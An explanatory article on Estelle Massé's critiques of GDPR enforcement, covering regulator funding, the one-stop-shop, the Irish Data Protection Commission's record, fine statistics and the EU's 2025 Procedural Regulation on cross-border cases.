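# Estelle Massé on GDPR enforcement gaps and their consequences for AI systems

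## How the GDPR is enforced and how Massé came to judge it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over the information that companies and public bodies hold about them, and an independent data protection authority in each country enforces it. Estelle Massé led the data protection work of the digital-rights organisation Access Now for most of the law's first five years. In *Four Years Under the EU GDPR*, Massé (2022) repeated Access Now's earlier description of the GDPR as "a legislative success but an enforcement failure". She dated the line to December 2020, although her footnote leads to the organisation's report of May 2021.

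According to *Estelle Masse*, a 2017 conference profile from re:publica, Massé took degrees in applied languages in France, Ireland and Spain, then a master's in European law at Granada. Her thesis was on how the EU and its member states share the job of protecting fundamental rights, which is close to where she later saw the GDPR's problems. She interned at European Digital Rights, a network of civil rights groups, and at UNESCO in Barcelona, and by 2017 she was a senior policy analyst at Access Now. Her last titles there were Europe Legislative Manager and Global Data Protection Lead, according to Access Now's archived bio.

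The bio also lists her as a member of the expert group that helps the European Commission, the EU's executive, apply the GDPR, so she had a formal role in the process she criticized. Access Now contributed to the annexes of the Commission's first evaluation of the law, published in June 2020.

Massé has since joined the Commission. The last item in Access Now's bio of her dates from 4 July 2023, and the Council of Europe's *CPDP 2024* (2024), a notice about a conference panel, lists her as speaking for "DG Justice" on 22 May 2024, so she moved between those dates. CPDP's speaker page, *Estelle Massé*, describes her as a policy officer in the international data flows unit of the Commission's justice department, focusing on Latin America and Africa. Her Access Now reports are evidence of what she argued up to 2023, but not of the Commission's position or her current views.

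### From a complaint to a binding decision

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes names, locations, customer numbers and the identifiers that advertising companies attach to phones. Gizmodo's *It's Been One Year Since GDPR Scared the Crap Out of Silicon Valley* described how opening one web page can send a visitor's device details, location and presumed interests to tens or hundreds of advertising firms, along with an ID used to track the visitor to the next site. The GDPR applies even if none of these firms knows the visitor's name.

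An authority can demand documents, inspect premises, issue a reprimand, order a company to delete data or stop using it, and impose a fine. Access Now explained in *On its first birthday, the GDPR needs to grow some teeth* (2019) that fines for serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. An order to stop using personal data may well cost a company more than the fine if its business depends on that data.

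A purely national case stays with one authority. Cross-border cases go through the one-stop-shop, the rule that a single authority leads all such cases against a given company. Suppose a woman in Vienna complains to the Austrian authority about a social network that makes its decisions about personal data in Dublin. Dublin is the network's main establishment, so the Irish Data Protection Commission becomes the lead authority and takes over the investigation. The Austrian authority stays in the case as a concerned authority, and so does any other authority whose residents the network's conduct substantially affects.

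When the Irish commission finishes investigating, Article 60 requires it to send the concerned authorities a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If nobody objects, the draft binds them all. If the Irish commission accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, which the others have two weeks to review. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes under Article 65 to the European Data Protection Board, the EU body in which the national authorities sit.

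The Board has one month to reach a decision by a two-thirds majority, or two months in a complex case. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority. The Irish commission must then adopt a final decision that follows the Board's, normally within a month. The Board rules only on the points raised in the objections, so how the lead authority framed its investigation still shapes the final decision.

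The dispute over the Irish draft decision on WhatsApp ended in Binding Decision 1/2021, which appears in the Board's annual report for that year, EDPB (2022). The same report lists a case under the urgency procedure of Article 66, in which Hamburg's authority asked the Board to order final measures against Facebook Ireland. In mid-2020, two years after the GDPR began to apply, nobody had triggered either dispute resolution or the urgency procedure, according to questions and answers on the Commission's evaluation at dataprotection.ro, the website of Romania's authority.

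These deadlines cover the last steps of a case: objections, the Board's vote and the final decision. The complainant should also hear within three months how her case is going, and she can go to court if she hears nothing. But the GDPR as adopted sets no fixed limit on how long a lead authority may investigate before it produces a draft decision, and a case can stay at that stage for years.

Massé recalled that the Commission's 2012 impact assessment for the proposed GDPR had found that people seldom went to court over data protection because they lacked information and feared the costs of losing. The drafters meant a complaint to an authority to be a quicker way to a remedy. By 2022, she wrote that year, frustrated complainants were considering the courts again.

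### Five yearly reports

Access Now published a report for each of the GDPR's first five anniversaries. The 2022 and 2023 reports carry the words "written by Estelle Massé". The 2019 report is listed under her profile on Access Now's website, which suggests that she wrote it or at least led the work. Access Now named no author in its announcements of the 2020 and 2021 reports and quoted Massé as its representative, so only the quotations can safely be attributed to her.

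The first worry was that the law would differ between member states. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, but the GDPR leaves national parliaments room to fill in details and make exceptions. Before it took effect, Access Now warned that this could defeat the purpose of giving someone in Bulgaria exactly the same rights as someone in Luxembourg. In June 2019, Access Now's *A GDPR progress report* found that many states had read the exceptions differently and that a few had passed measures contradicting the GDPR. In the clearest example, Spain's parliament let political parties collect personal data from public web pages and use it in election campaigns, until the Spanish Constitutional Court struck the provision down in May 2019 (Access Now, 2020).

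Access Now said it was "too soon to say" whether the GDPR had succeeded or failed, and that nobody could expect radical change in twelve months. Massé similarly described "mixed results" to Gizmodo and called the first year "quite slow". Access Now was already asking governments to give the authorities more money and staff, but this was one request among several.

A year later that request had become the main theme. In its January 2020 paper for the Commission's expert group, Access Now attributed the slow start partly to a lack of resources and partly to the reorganisation that most authorities had gone through. It added that after twenty months the Irish authority had not yet decided any complaint or investigation. Access Now took a harsher tone with its report of 25 May 2020. In the press release it described authorities as "crippled by a lack of resources", and only nine of the thirty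 it had data on were satisfied with what they had. People remembered Massé's remark that Europe might have the best data protection law in the world, but that it risked being "as useful as a chocolate teapot" without enforcement.

In an interview that June, Massé went a little further than Access Now, whose published recommendations had made national governments responsible for funding the authorities. *How EU Authorities See GDPR Effectiveness Two Years In* (Eddy, 2020) reported her view that the money should come from the EU itself, because companies could otherwise shop around for a country that would apply the law less strictly. A government that hosts a large technology company has some reason to underfund its regulator, and EU funding would remove that option.

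The 2020 report also criticized authorities for enforcing the GDPR against the wrong people, a problem that more money would not have solved. Courts and authorities in Poland, Romania, Hungary and Slovakia had used the law against journalists and civic groups, for instance by trying to force news outlets to reveal their sources. Later editions gave this subject less room.

By 2021 the emphasis had moved from money to procedure. Access Now's *GDPR*, the summary of that year's report, still mentioned thin budgets, but it also reported the authorities' own complaints about poor tools for communicating with each other, incompatible national procedures, slow cooperation, and trouble working out who was in charge of a case. Major cases were "stuck due to procedural issues". These problems need a different remedy, because a bigger budget lets an authority hire more staff but does not change a national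 law that stops it from sharing a file with a colleague abroad.

In 2021, Access Now nevertheless proposed remedies within the existing law: a shared communication tool, clearer guidelines on the one-stop-shop, more use of the urgency procedure and more resources. A year later, Massé had concluded that these would not be enough. In her 2022 report, she pointed out that the Board had already issued guidance on cooperation under Article 60, but authorities still followed their national procedures. The Data Protection Law Scholars Network, a group of academics, had also found in a study for Access Now that authorities differed on which complaints they admitted, what they told the complainant and how a case would end. Guidance could not override national procedure, so Massé called on the Commission to propose a separate, binding law on enforcement to sit alongside the GDPR.

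The Commission took up the idea of a separate law, and in *Five Years Under the EU GDPR*, Massé (2023) wanted it to include a fixed deadline for each stage of a complaint, an equal hearing for the complainant and the company, access to the case documents for both, and the same rules for national and cross-border cases. She also described how slow enforcement had led some companies to weigh the risk of a fine for each obligation and comply only where the risk looked high, treating the GDPR as an "a la carte" menu. Companies had a clear incentive to do this, but her evidence that they did is thinner than her evidence on procedure, because the report does not measure how many did.

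The Commission proposed the Procedural Regulation in July 2023, and the last item in Massé's Access Now bio is a press release criticising the proposal. Access Now published its next report in November 2024, after Massé had left. It covered "pay or consent" schemes, in which users must pay to avoid tracking. Scoop's *Six Years Of GDPR* (2024) carried the announcement, in which Chiara Manfredini spoke for the organisation.

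### Why she wanted the GDPR left alone

Although their emphasis changed, Access Now and Massé consistently opposed reforming the GDPR's text. Access Now wrote in January 2020 that it saw no need to reform the rules, and in 2021 it answered the question of reform with "No — at least not yet". In 2022 Massé wanted a recast "off the table, at least in the near future", and in 2023 she welcomed the Commission's plan because it left the GDPR untouched. Her objections were about timing and risk, and the wording left room for improving the text later.

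In 2022, Massé reasoned that if the failure lies in enforcement, rewriting what the GDPR demands of companies would probably not fix it and might weaken protections that people had fought hard to get. A company that ignores the current text has no obvious reason to obey a new one. Access Now quoted her that year as saying that the GDPR's effects were hard to see "not because the law is flawed" but because it "continues to be ignored".

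The GDPR's history gave reason to fear its dilution. In June 2020, Massé recalled in The Parliament Magazine's *European Commission says GDPR has met 'most of its objectives'* that the law had survived nearly five years of negotiation, more than 3,000 amendments and one of the most aggressive lobbying campaigns the EU had seen. She did not present this as an argument against reform at the time, but someone who had watched that process would understandably not want to repeat it. There was also pressure for reform. On the day the 2021 report came out, Access Now's GDPR tag page listed a news story with a headline about the law's "chief architect" calling for an overhaul.

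The view "good law, bad enforcement" holds only if one sets aside the GDPR's enforcement chapters, because the one-stop-shop and Articles 60 and 65 are as much a part of the law as the rights are. The Irish Times' 2020 column *Enforcement proves the Achilles heel for GDPR* drew the opposite conclusion from the same budget figures, arguing that the failure lay "at the heart of the GDPR", in a design that pits single states against global companies. Helen Dixon, who led the Irish commission through the GDPR's first years, has since called the one-stop-shop "at best a partial success", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues*.

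Massé's separate law was meant to get around this by fixing the procedure without opening the rights to negotiation. That works well enough for rules on deadlines and hearings, which fill gaps in the existing articles. It is harder to see how it would work for another of her 2022 suggestions, giving the Board more power in large cross-border cases. That would change who decides, and so alter the GDPR in substance even if its text stayed the same.

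The EU is meanwhile considering changes to the GDPR itself through the Digital Omnibus, a Commission package of amendments to EU digital laws. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores members of the European Parliament on their proposals, counts more than 1,000 amendments and rates some as protecting privacy and others as reducing it. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for justice, insisted in November 2026 that simplification does not mean "lowering standards or weakening protections", according to Duball (2026) in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

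## What the authorities had to work with and what they produced

Massé's explanation of the enforcement gaps began with the authorities' funding. The GDPR makes it easy to complain and obliges an authority to handle every complaint, however trivial. If complaints increase faster than staff, cases are delayed. Investigations that an authority opens itself tend to wait longest because no complainant is asking about them, but they may be the only way to catch a breach that nobody affected has noticed.

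By May 2019 authorities had gained staff and money, but the increases "paled in comparison" to the complaints and breach notifications coming in, according to *GDPR at One* (2019), a report by the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists. A year later Access Now warned that an authority on a tight budget may prefer to settle an investigation of a large technology company on terms that suit the company. Settling avoids the years of hearings and appeals that a contested case can involve.

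Its main evidence was the authorities' own accounts, and only nine of the 30 said they were content with their resources. Helen Dixon of the Irish commission had said publicly that she was disappointed not to get the funding she had asked for, according to The Irish Times' *GDPR is two years old but still lacking resources*. The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever* reported that only six national authorities had more than ten technical investigators, and that seven EU states had just one or two.

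### Complaints and fines

In the same 2020 report, Access Now counted 231 fines and sanctions between May 2018 and March 2020, and 144,376 complaints between May 2018 and May 2019. The resulting ratio of one sanction for every 625 complaints means very little, partly because the sanctions cover 22 months and the complaints only 12. At the same rate, complaints would have reached about 265,000 by March 2020, which would make sanctions look even rarer. But a complaint from May 2019 might lead to a fine in 2021, a single fine can deal with hundreds of complaints, and some fines come from investigations that no complaint prompted. Many complaints also rightly end without a fine, because they are unfounded or because the company gives the person what she asked for.

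The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, later made a better comparison, using cases and fines from the same years. Its *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025) covers both complaints and the authorities' own investigations from 2018 to 2023. The share ending in a fine ranged from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands, but these figures don't show how many of the other cases deserved one. noyb also compared the 378 fines that Spain's authority issued in 2022 with 3.7 million Spanish speeding tickets. That comparison is unfair because a speed camera records offences automatically, while somebody has to investigate a complaint.

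Massé took the totals in her 2022 and 2023 reports from the Enforcement Tracker, a public database run by the law firm CMS. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) contains the newest figures in that series.

| Counted up to | Number | Total value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 231 fines and sanctions | – | Access Now |
| March 2021 | 593 fines and sanctions | – | Access Now |
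| June 2022 | 1,132 fines | €1.64 billion | Massé |
| May 2023 | 1,641 fines | €2.79 billion | Massé |
| March 2026 | 2,685 fines | €6.11 billion | CMS |

The number of fines rose by about 64% between the last two rows, while their value more than doubled. Much of the increase in value came from the €1.2 billion fine that the Irish commission imposed on Meta later in May 2023.

The tracker misses many fines, because some countries do not publish them. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counted over 6,680 fines, worth around €4.2 billion. Nearly two years later, CMS had found only 3,062, including those with incomplete details. The official value fits the tracker's series well, so the missing fines are probably mostly small.

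The total value of the fines is uncertain for other reasons too. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court set aside the €746 million fine against Amazon and sent the case back to the authority. CMS's data runs to 1 March, so its total probably still includes the fine, which would make up about an eighth of it. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) gives a higher total of €7.1 billion up to January 2026. That figure predates the Luxembourg ruling and may include French fines under separate rules on electronic communications.

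Massé warned in 2022 that fines "are not and should not be the single metric to measure enforcement", although she called the total "significant and deterrent work". Fines leave out orders and reprimands, and the German authorities alone took 3,261 decisions imposing a corrective measure in 2022, by the European Commission's count. They also leave out more than 20,000 complaints that authorities closed through amicable settlements. A fine doesn't show how long the complainant waited or whether the company changed how it used her data. The European total also depends heavily on Ireland, which accounts for €4.04 billion of the €7.1 billion in DLA Piper's survey.

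Fines still deserve attention because they seem to influence the people who decide how far a company complies. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said a fine against their own company would push its decision makers towards compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines against other organisations. These are respondents' opinions about what would work, and noyb campaigns for more fines, so the survey is weaker evidence than a measured change in behaviour.

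### Independence and misuse of the law

Access Now criticised the authorities' conduct as well as their funding. In January 2020 it objected that Spain's authority and the advertising body IAB Spain had jointly published guidelines on cookies, the small files websites use to recognise and track visitors. The guidelines contradicted those of most other EU authorities, and IAB Spain had an economic interest in what the guidelines allowed. Access Now argued that some authorities had come to see themselves as partners of the companies they supervise, when their first duty under Article 51 is to protect people's rights.

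Authorities need to talk to companies, and businesses told the Commission that early dialogue helps them comply, but writing the rules with them is harder to defend. Yet Spain has led CMS's ranking by number of published fines for seven years in a row, so its data protection authority's closeness to the advertising industry in 2020 did not stop it from fining companies in general.

The cases against journalists in Romania, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia were more serious. An investigative article contains personal data about the people in it, and the GDPR lets people ask where an organisation got their data. Such a demand can expose a newsroom's source. Massé told Eddy in 2020 that the GDPR requires respect for freedom of expression and "clearly does not authorize" what had happened. She thought people were "testing the boundaries of the law", and acknowledged that the text might need clarification.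 Access Now also condemned Hungary for limiting GDPR rights during the COVID-19 crisis. A bigger budget could make matters worse where the authority itself misuses the law.

The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) later asked the authorities about outside pressure. *GDPR in practice* (2024) draws on 70 interviews that FRA conducted at the Commission's request in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities, FRA spoke separately to the head, an official responsible for cooperation and an official who handled complaints or investigations. The interviews were confidential and FRA did not check the statements, so they are good evidence of what staff experience but weaker evidence of its causes.

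Most interviewees said their authority worked independently of government and parliament. The budget was the weak point, because in most states a ministry has to approve the authority's funding request. In one state, that ministry also ran large databases of sensitive personal data that the authority was supposed to supervise. Budget officials in four states had refused increases, arguing that the authority's job had not changed.

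In 2020, Access Now asked governments to give the authorities more money and staff, including technical staff. It also asked the Commission to open infringement procedures against states that underfunded their authority, failed to guarantee its independence or allowed misuse of the GDPR against the press and civil society. Such procedures can lead to a case against a government at the EU's Court of Justice. When the Commission said in June 2020 that it was ready to use them, Access Now quoted Massé saying the EU "must put its money where its mouth is". In her 2022 report, Massé again called for more money and technical staff, and for governments to guarantee the authorities' legal and financial independence.

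The Commission has used this power, but apparently not over funding. The cases it listed in 2024 concerned the independence of Belgium's authority and the right of people in Finland and Sweden to go to court when an authority does not handle their complaint. Underfunding would be harder to prove because Article 52 of the GDPR requires states to provide the resources "necessary" for the authority's tasks but gives no figure. The Commission would first have to show how much is enough. The independent reviews of each authority's workload that FRA has proposed could supply that evidence.

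### Is money the main cause?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, reported in *5 years* (2023) that the combined budget of the authorities in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein had roughly doubled since 2016, to about a third of a billion euros in 2022. The Irish authority's budget had grown from under €5 million to €23 million, behind only those of Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and France. It had still finished few major cases, and ICCL concluded that a lack of funding "does not appear to be the primary cause".

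Ireland's place in the ranking proves less than ICCL suggests. The Irish commission leads cases against Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok for the whole EU, so a fair test would compare its budget with that workload. *Ireland, Luxembourg Lag in Support for Policing EU Data Privacy Compliance* (Insurance Journal, 2020) reported a similar point from the European Commission, which said that authorities across the EU had gained 42% more staff and 49% more money since 2016, but that Ireland and Luxembourg might need more than their populations would suggest. Money also takes time to have an effect, since an investigator hired in 2022 could do nothing about the delays of 2019.

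ICCL's side has a stronger argument in what authorities produced with their money. By May 2021 Spain's authority had submitted 41 draft decisions in cross-border cases, with a smaller budget and fewer staff than Ireland's, according to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*. Some of those cases were probably simpler than an investigation of Google or Meta, but the gap in output is hard to explain by funding. Luxembourg's authority imposed its Amazon fine in 2021, and its budget in 2022 was only about €8 million.

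noyb went further than ICCL and argued that authorities lack political will. It pointed to the Netherlands, where the authority's budget grew by 62% between 2020 and 2024 without a significant increase in fines. In 2023 the Dutch authority spent almost €37 million and imposed fines of €1.98 million. But noyb's figures for fines stop there, and the authority has since imposed a €290 million fine over transfers of drivers' data to the United States, which CMS records. One large case can overturn a comparison based on a single year.

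The authorities disagree with both groups. In the EDPB's *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022), most said they had too little money, and even more said they had too few staff. Germany's 18 authorities, which together had nearly a third of the money in ICCL's count, said they could give complaints and breach notifications only "basic processing". Estonia's authority could afford to fill just 16 positions, and its staff turnover had been above 30% over the previous two years. In Italy, 61 of the 200 posts provided for by law were empty, so official staffing figures can overstate how many people are at work.

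The European Commission found that resources continued to grow between 2020 and 2024, with all but two authorities gaining staff and all but one gaining budget. Ireland's staff grew the most, by 79%. Only five authorities considered their staffing adequate. These assessments call for some caution, because any public body has a reason to say it needs more money. But FRA found two authorities where legal officers said they lacked the resources to open certain investigations, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. If authorities complained mainly to win bigger budgets, one would expect the complaints to come from managers.

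The claim that complaints keep rising is less secure. One interviewee told FRA that claims at their authority had grown by 80% in two years. Across the EU, the Commission reported "over 100 000" complaints a year in 2024, and Access Now gave a figure of 144,376 for the GDPR's first year. These figures show no clear increase, though they may use different definitions. The median time to close a complaint ranged from one to twelve months across countries. Staff shortages therefore explain backlogs of ordinary complaints fairly well, but they don't explain the few very large cases that took years as well.

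Extra money would probably matter most to the authorities that have the least. ICCL counted ten national authorities with budgets still under €2 million in 2022, and FRA found that newer authorities and those in smaller states suffered most from shortages. In two countries the authority could investigate only in the capital because travel cost too much.

Technical expertise is scarce even at some authorities whose budgets have grown. Interviewees in almost ten states told FRA that they had too few IT experts, and one authority had only two. At least eight authorities had lost specialists they trained to better-paid jobs in companies. National rules often limit what an authority can pay, so a larger budget does not necessarily let it compete for specialists. Several interviewees said authorities were mostly unprepared to understand and supervise new technologies such as AI systems, and interviewees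 in two states said they lacked the equipment. FRA finished these interviews more than a year before the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, entered into force and gave some of the same authorities further duties.

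## Why cross-border complaints stall and what Massé proposed

In her 2022 report, Massé traced the slow progress of the largest cases to the one-stop-shop. She cited European Data Protection Board figures showing that lead authorities circulated 209 draft decisions in 2021 and that 141 final decisions followed. By June 2022, the authorities had resolved none of the roughly 50 cross-border cases that noyb had brought.

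The Board's figures look better than noyb's because they count only cases that reached a draft. They leave out complaints that the lead authority is still investigating or hasn't opened, so they can look good even if contested cases wait while many simple ones go through. An earlier count fits that reading. In *Europe’s enforcement paralysis*, a report for ICCL, Ryan and Toner (2021) examined 197 final cross-border decisions from May 2018 to July 2021. These most often concerned an individual's own rights, especially the right to have data erased, and only 44% included a fine, an order or a reprimand.

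### Where the cases get stuck

Massé named Ireland, Luxembourg and, to a lesser extent, the Netherlands as the countries the system depends on. Luxembourg matters mainly because of Amazon and PayPal.

By number, complaints are less concentrated in Ireland than her account suggests. Ryan and Toner found that Ireland received 21% of the complaints that authorities referred to each other, and that seven countries together received 72%. But eight companies, including Meta, Google and Airbnb, accounted for 87% of the complaints sent to Ireland, according to an ICCL finding reported in The Independent's *75% of Irish data watchdog’s GDPR decisions since 2018 overruled*. A delay in Ireland therefore affects only a few companies but a very large share of Europe's internet users.

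Massé also wrote that the Irish commission regularly failed to involve the other authorities, or involved them late, so it often decided alone whether a complaint was admissible and what to investigate. It could also put its own investigations ahead of cases from campaign groups. She warned that the whole cross-border system could fail if this "lone enforcer approach" continued.

The scope of an investigation matters because it is hard to change later. Suppose a complainant says a social network has no legal right to use her data for advertising, but the lead authority looks only at whether the network's privacy notice was clear. The concerned authorities may not learn this until they receive the draft decision, perhaps three years later. They can object, but nobody will have gathered the evidence on advertising.

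One such dispute became public in January 2023, after the Board had told the Irish commission to investigate Meta further. The Irish commission said the Board could not "instruct and direct an authority to engage in open-ended and speculative investigation", and that it would ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul the direction. Access Now (2023), which lists Massé as its contact, quoted this response in a reply to a European Commission consultation. The Irish commission had a point, since the GDPR makes each authority independent. But the one-stop-shop keeps the other authorities from running the case, so if the lead authority alone sets the scope, nobody may ever examine the rest of a complaint. The EU's General Court dismissed the Irish challenge in January 2025.

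National law also causes delays. Massé noted that it sometimes prevents a lead authority from sharing its draft or evidence with other authorities. A complaint can also go through two admissibility checks, because the GDPR has no rule on which authority decides admissibility. Access Now reported cases in which the lead authority declared a complaint inadmissible after the authority that received it had accepted it.

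### The complaint study

Massé relied on *The right to lodge a data protection complaint* (González Fuster, Ausloos and colleagues, 2022) for evidence that complainants are treated unequally. The Data Protection Law Scholars Network produced the study for Access Now, and Massé reviewed it, so it is not independent support for her view, although readers can check its method.

The scholars analysed the law, then worked through the websites of authorities in eleven countries as someone with a complaint would. They also read the Board's public register of one-stop-shop decisions and internal Board documents. On most websites they easily found out how to complain. Complaining from another member state was much harder, even though Article 77 lets people complain where they live, where they work or where the breach took place. Authorities asked for different evidence, said little about what would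 happen next, and barely mentioned that another country's authority might take over.

National laws also added grounds for refusal that the GDPR does not contain. Greece's authority, for instance, may reject a complaint for being "manifestly vague".

When authorities reject a cross-border complaint, Article 60(8) requires the authority that received it to adopt the decision, because a complainant can challenge an authority only in the courts of that authority's country. Under this rule, the woman in Vienna should be able to sue in Austria. But González Fuster and colleagues found rejections in the register that appeared to come from a different authority, for reasons they could not establish, and this problem has more serious consequences. They also found confusion over "amicable settlements", which the GDPR mentions only in a recital (an explanatory paragraph before its articles). The Board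 considered that Article 60(8) does not necessarily apply to these settlements.

The study is good evidence that people's route to a remedy depends on where they live. But its sample of websites did not include Ireland or Luxembourg, so it cannot show that the main lead authorities treat complainants worse than others do. Websites also don't show how officials handle a complaint once they have it.

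### Ireland's figures and Ireland's defence

ICCL's best-known claim is that 98% of Ireland's major cross-border cases were unresolved in May 2021. Ryan and Toner took the 164 cases in which the Irish commission had confirmed it was the lead authority, and subtracted the four draft decisions it had sent to other countries' authorities in three years. In the six other countries with the most referred complaints, authorities had produced drafts for 9% to 52% of their cases. This method counts every case without a draft as unresolved, which overstates the number if some ended in a settlement. But Ryan and Toner applied it to all seven countries, and Ireland came far behind the rest.

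The Irish commission's own count looks very different. In its annual report for 2021, it said it had "concluded" 626 of the 969 cross-border complaints received since May 2018, or about 65%. In *Annual report and remarks on the occasion of its launch*, a letter to Helen Dixon on ICCL's behalf, Herrick (2022) objected that the report did not explain what "concluded" meant, and that only five complaints had been the subject of draft or final decisions in 2021. Two weeks later the commission published detailed statistics and said in the announcement, *DPC publishes statistical report on handling of cross-border complaints under GDPR's One-Stop-Shop* (Data Protection Commission, 2022), that public commentary mostly rested on information that was "incomplete and lacking context".

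Both figures can be right, because one counts complaints closed and the other counts cases with a draft decision. Most of the difference probably comes from settlements. According to The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog’s data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023), ICCL found that the Irish commission used amicable resolution for 83% of cross-border complaints. A settlement may get one person's data deleted fairly quickly, but it doesn't determine whether the company broke the law, and everyone else in the same position has to complain separately.

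Dixon defended the slow pace of the large cases as care. In her annual report for 2019, she saw "little benefit in mass-producing decisions, only to have them overturned by the courts", as quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC warning on ‘quick-fix’ solutions*. What happened to Luxembourg's Amazon fine suggests that this risk is real. She later called 2021 "a year of strong regulatory results", according to Silicon Republic's *Helen Dixon defends Irish data watchdog’s performance in 2021 report* (2022). That year the Irish commission finished five large inquiries and sent out four draft decisions. Ryan and Toner had also counted four drafts for the three years to May 2021, though the two periods overlap.

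ICCL's second figure suggests that Ireland's decisions often failed review by other authorities, which careful decisions should survive. In May 2023, ICCL reported that the Board had overruled 75% of the Irish commission's decisions in EU-level cases by majority vote, usually to demand tougher action. ICCL took the decisions from the Board's register and added three from January 2023 that were not yet listed there. Without those three, the share was 88%. Three cases could change the result that much only if the total was small, about twenty decisions, so the percentage is fragile.

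ICCL's *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023) acknowledged that Dixon had rejected the report on Irish television and did not accept that other authorities had "overruled" her office. It also confirmed that the figures left out amicable resolutions. "Overruled" is too strong a word, since the Board may change one finding or raise a fine and leave the rest of a draft decision standing. Still, the corrections mostly require tougher action, and that pattern is hard to attribute to chance even though the count is small.

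The Irish parliament's justice committee was also critical, writing in July 2021 that it feared "citizens’ fundamental rights are in peril". Almost eighteen months later, the Irish commission complained of "a number of inaccuracies" in the committee's report, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data protection watchdog in dispute with Dáil committee over 'inaccurate data'*. The committee replied that it was satisfied with how it had produced the report.

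### A way around the lead authority

One of Massé's 2022 proposals would have bypassed the Irish regulator without any new law. A company can use the one-stop-shop only if it has a main establishment in the EU. Massé argued that the European offices of large technology companies often do not make the decisions about personal data, or make them jointly with a headquarters outside the EU. Such a company would have no main establishment and therefore no lead authority, so potentially every authority could act against it. A company might also have a main establishment for some of its activities and not for others. She urged authorities to check whether a company had a main establishment, and for which activities, instead of accepting what it told them.

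The Board reached much the same reading in February 2024, when it said that the one-stop-shop does not apply if a company takes these decisions outside the EU. But the argument has weaknesses as a general remedy. A company can respond by giving its Dublin office formal power over the decisions, and an outside authority will find it hard to prove that the office doesn't really make them. An authority that wrongly treats the one-stop-shop as inapplicable may lose in court years later because it lacked jurisdiction. Even if it is right, the company could face many separate investigations with conflicting results, which the one-stop-shop was meant to prevent. Authorities might therefore achieve more by threatening a company with the loss of the one-stop-shop than by acting on the threat.

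### Massé's timetable

In 2023 Massé set out a schedule for handling cross-border complaints. Access Now had already proposed it to the Commission that March. In the first month, the authorities would agree on the lead authority, admissibility and the scope of the investigation. The complainant would have 15 days to object, and the Board would settle disagreements between authorities within another 15 days.

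The lead authority would finish investigating by month six. Until then it would update its colleagues every fortnight, share every document and hear both sides at least once. A draft decision would follow by month eight. The other authorities would have the usual four weeks to object. If none did, the lead authority would adopt the decision within four more weeks, by about month ten. If the case went to the Board, the whole process would take about twelve to fourteen months. The lead authority would have a month to deal with the objections, the Board would have one to three months to decide, and the lead authority would then have three weeks to adopt the result.

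The investigation is the most ambitious part of the schedule, and neither Massé nor Access Now gave evidence that an authority could investigate a company like Meta in five months. Access Now seems to have recognized this difficulty, because in its March paper it suggested a slow track of up to 24 months for especially complex cases. It also suggested a six-month fast track for cases where earlier decisions had already settled the law.

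### What the EU adopted

The Commission proposed the Procedural Regulation on 4 July 2023. Its main way to prevent late surprises was the "summary of key issues". The European Commission's *Data protection* (2023) explained that the lead authority uses this summary to tell the others early on what it is investigating and what it thinks so far. Massé responded the same day in Access Now's *European Commission plan to improve GDPR enforcement will limit people’s access*. Access Now said the proposal clarified how authorities should work together but restricted people's part in their own complaints. Massé asked for clear deadlines and for a law that "empowers, not disenfranchises" people.

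After Massé left, Access Now kept making the same objection. In February 2025, Access Now and 31 other groups told the negotiators that the draft was a "missed opportunity" in Access Now's *Now or never*. They wanted complainants and companies to have the same right to a hearing and the same access to the file, and warned that some of the new steps might make procedures longer. In a letter that May, Access Now said the draft also gave lead authorities too much control over files and confidentiality, and that its deadlines might be very long.

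The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, reached a deal on 16 June 2025. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025), applies from 2 April 2027. A lead authority must circulate a draft decision within 15 months of confirming that it is in charge, and can extend this by up to 12 months in exceptionally complex cases. The table compares the resulting limits with Massé's, counting from the day of the complaint and including the full twelve weeks the new law allows for passing the case on and confirming the lead authority.

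| Latest point, in months | Massé's timetable | Procedural Regulation | With the full extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft decision | 8 | about 18 | about 30 |
| Final decision, no objections | about 10 | about 20 | about 32 |
| Final decision after the Board rules | 12 to 14 | about 25 to 27 | about 37 to 39 |

Massé thus got deadlines, but they are roughly twice as long as those she proposed. A simplified procedure for clear cases shortens the 15 months only to 12, compared with six in Access Now's fast track. Missing a deadline also has limited consequences. Under Article 14, a late step remains valid, so a company cannot escape a decision because it came late. A court must take missed deadlines into account when a complainant sues an authority for inaction. If a lead authority overruns an extended deadline, a concerned authority that had warned of a need to act can take provisional measures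 in its own country.

The new law meets her demands on cooperation more fully. Authorities must share a long list of documents, normally within a week, through a common electronic file. The authority that receives a complaint decides whether it is admissible, and the lead authority must accept that decision, although national rules on matters such as language and time limits still apply. The summary of key issues is due within three months. If the authorities still disagree about the scope of a complaint, the lead authority must ask the Board for a binding decision. This directly addresses the problem of narrow investigations, but it does not cover investigations that an authority opens on its own initiative. It also relies on the concerned authorities to raise concerns early, since one that does not generally loses the right to object to the scope later.

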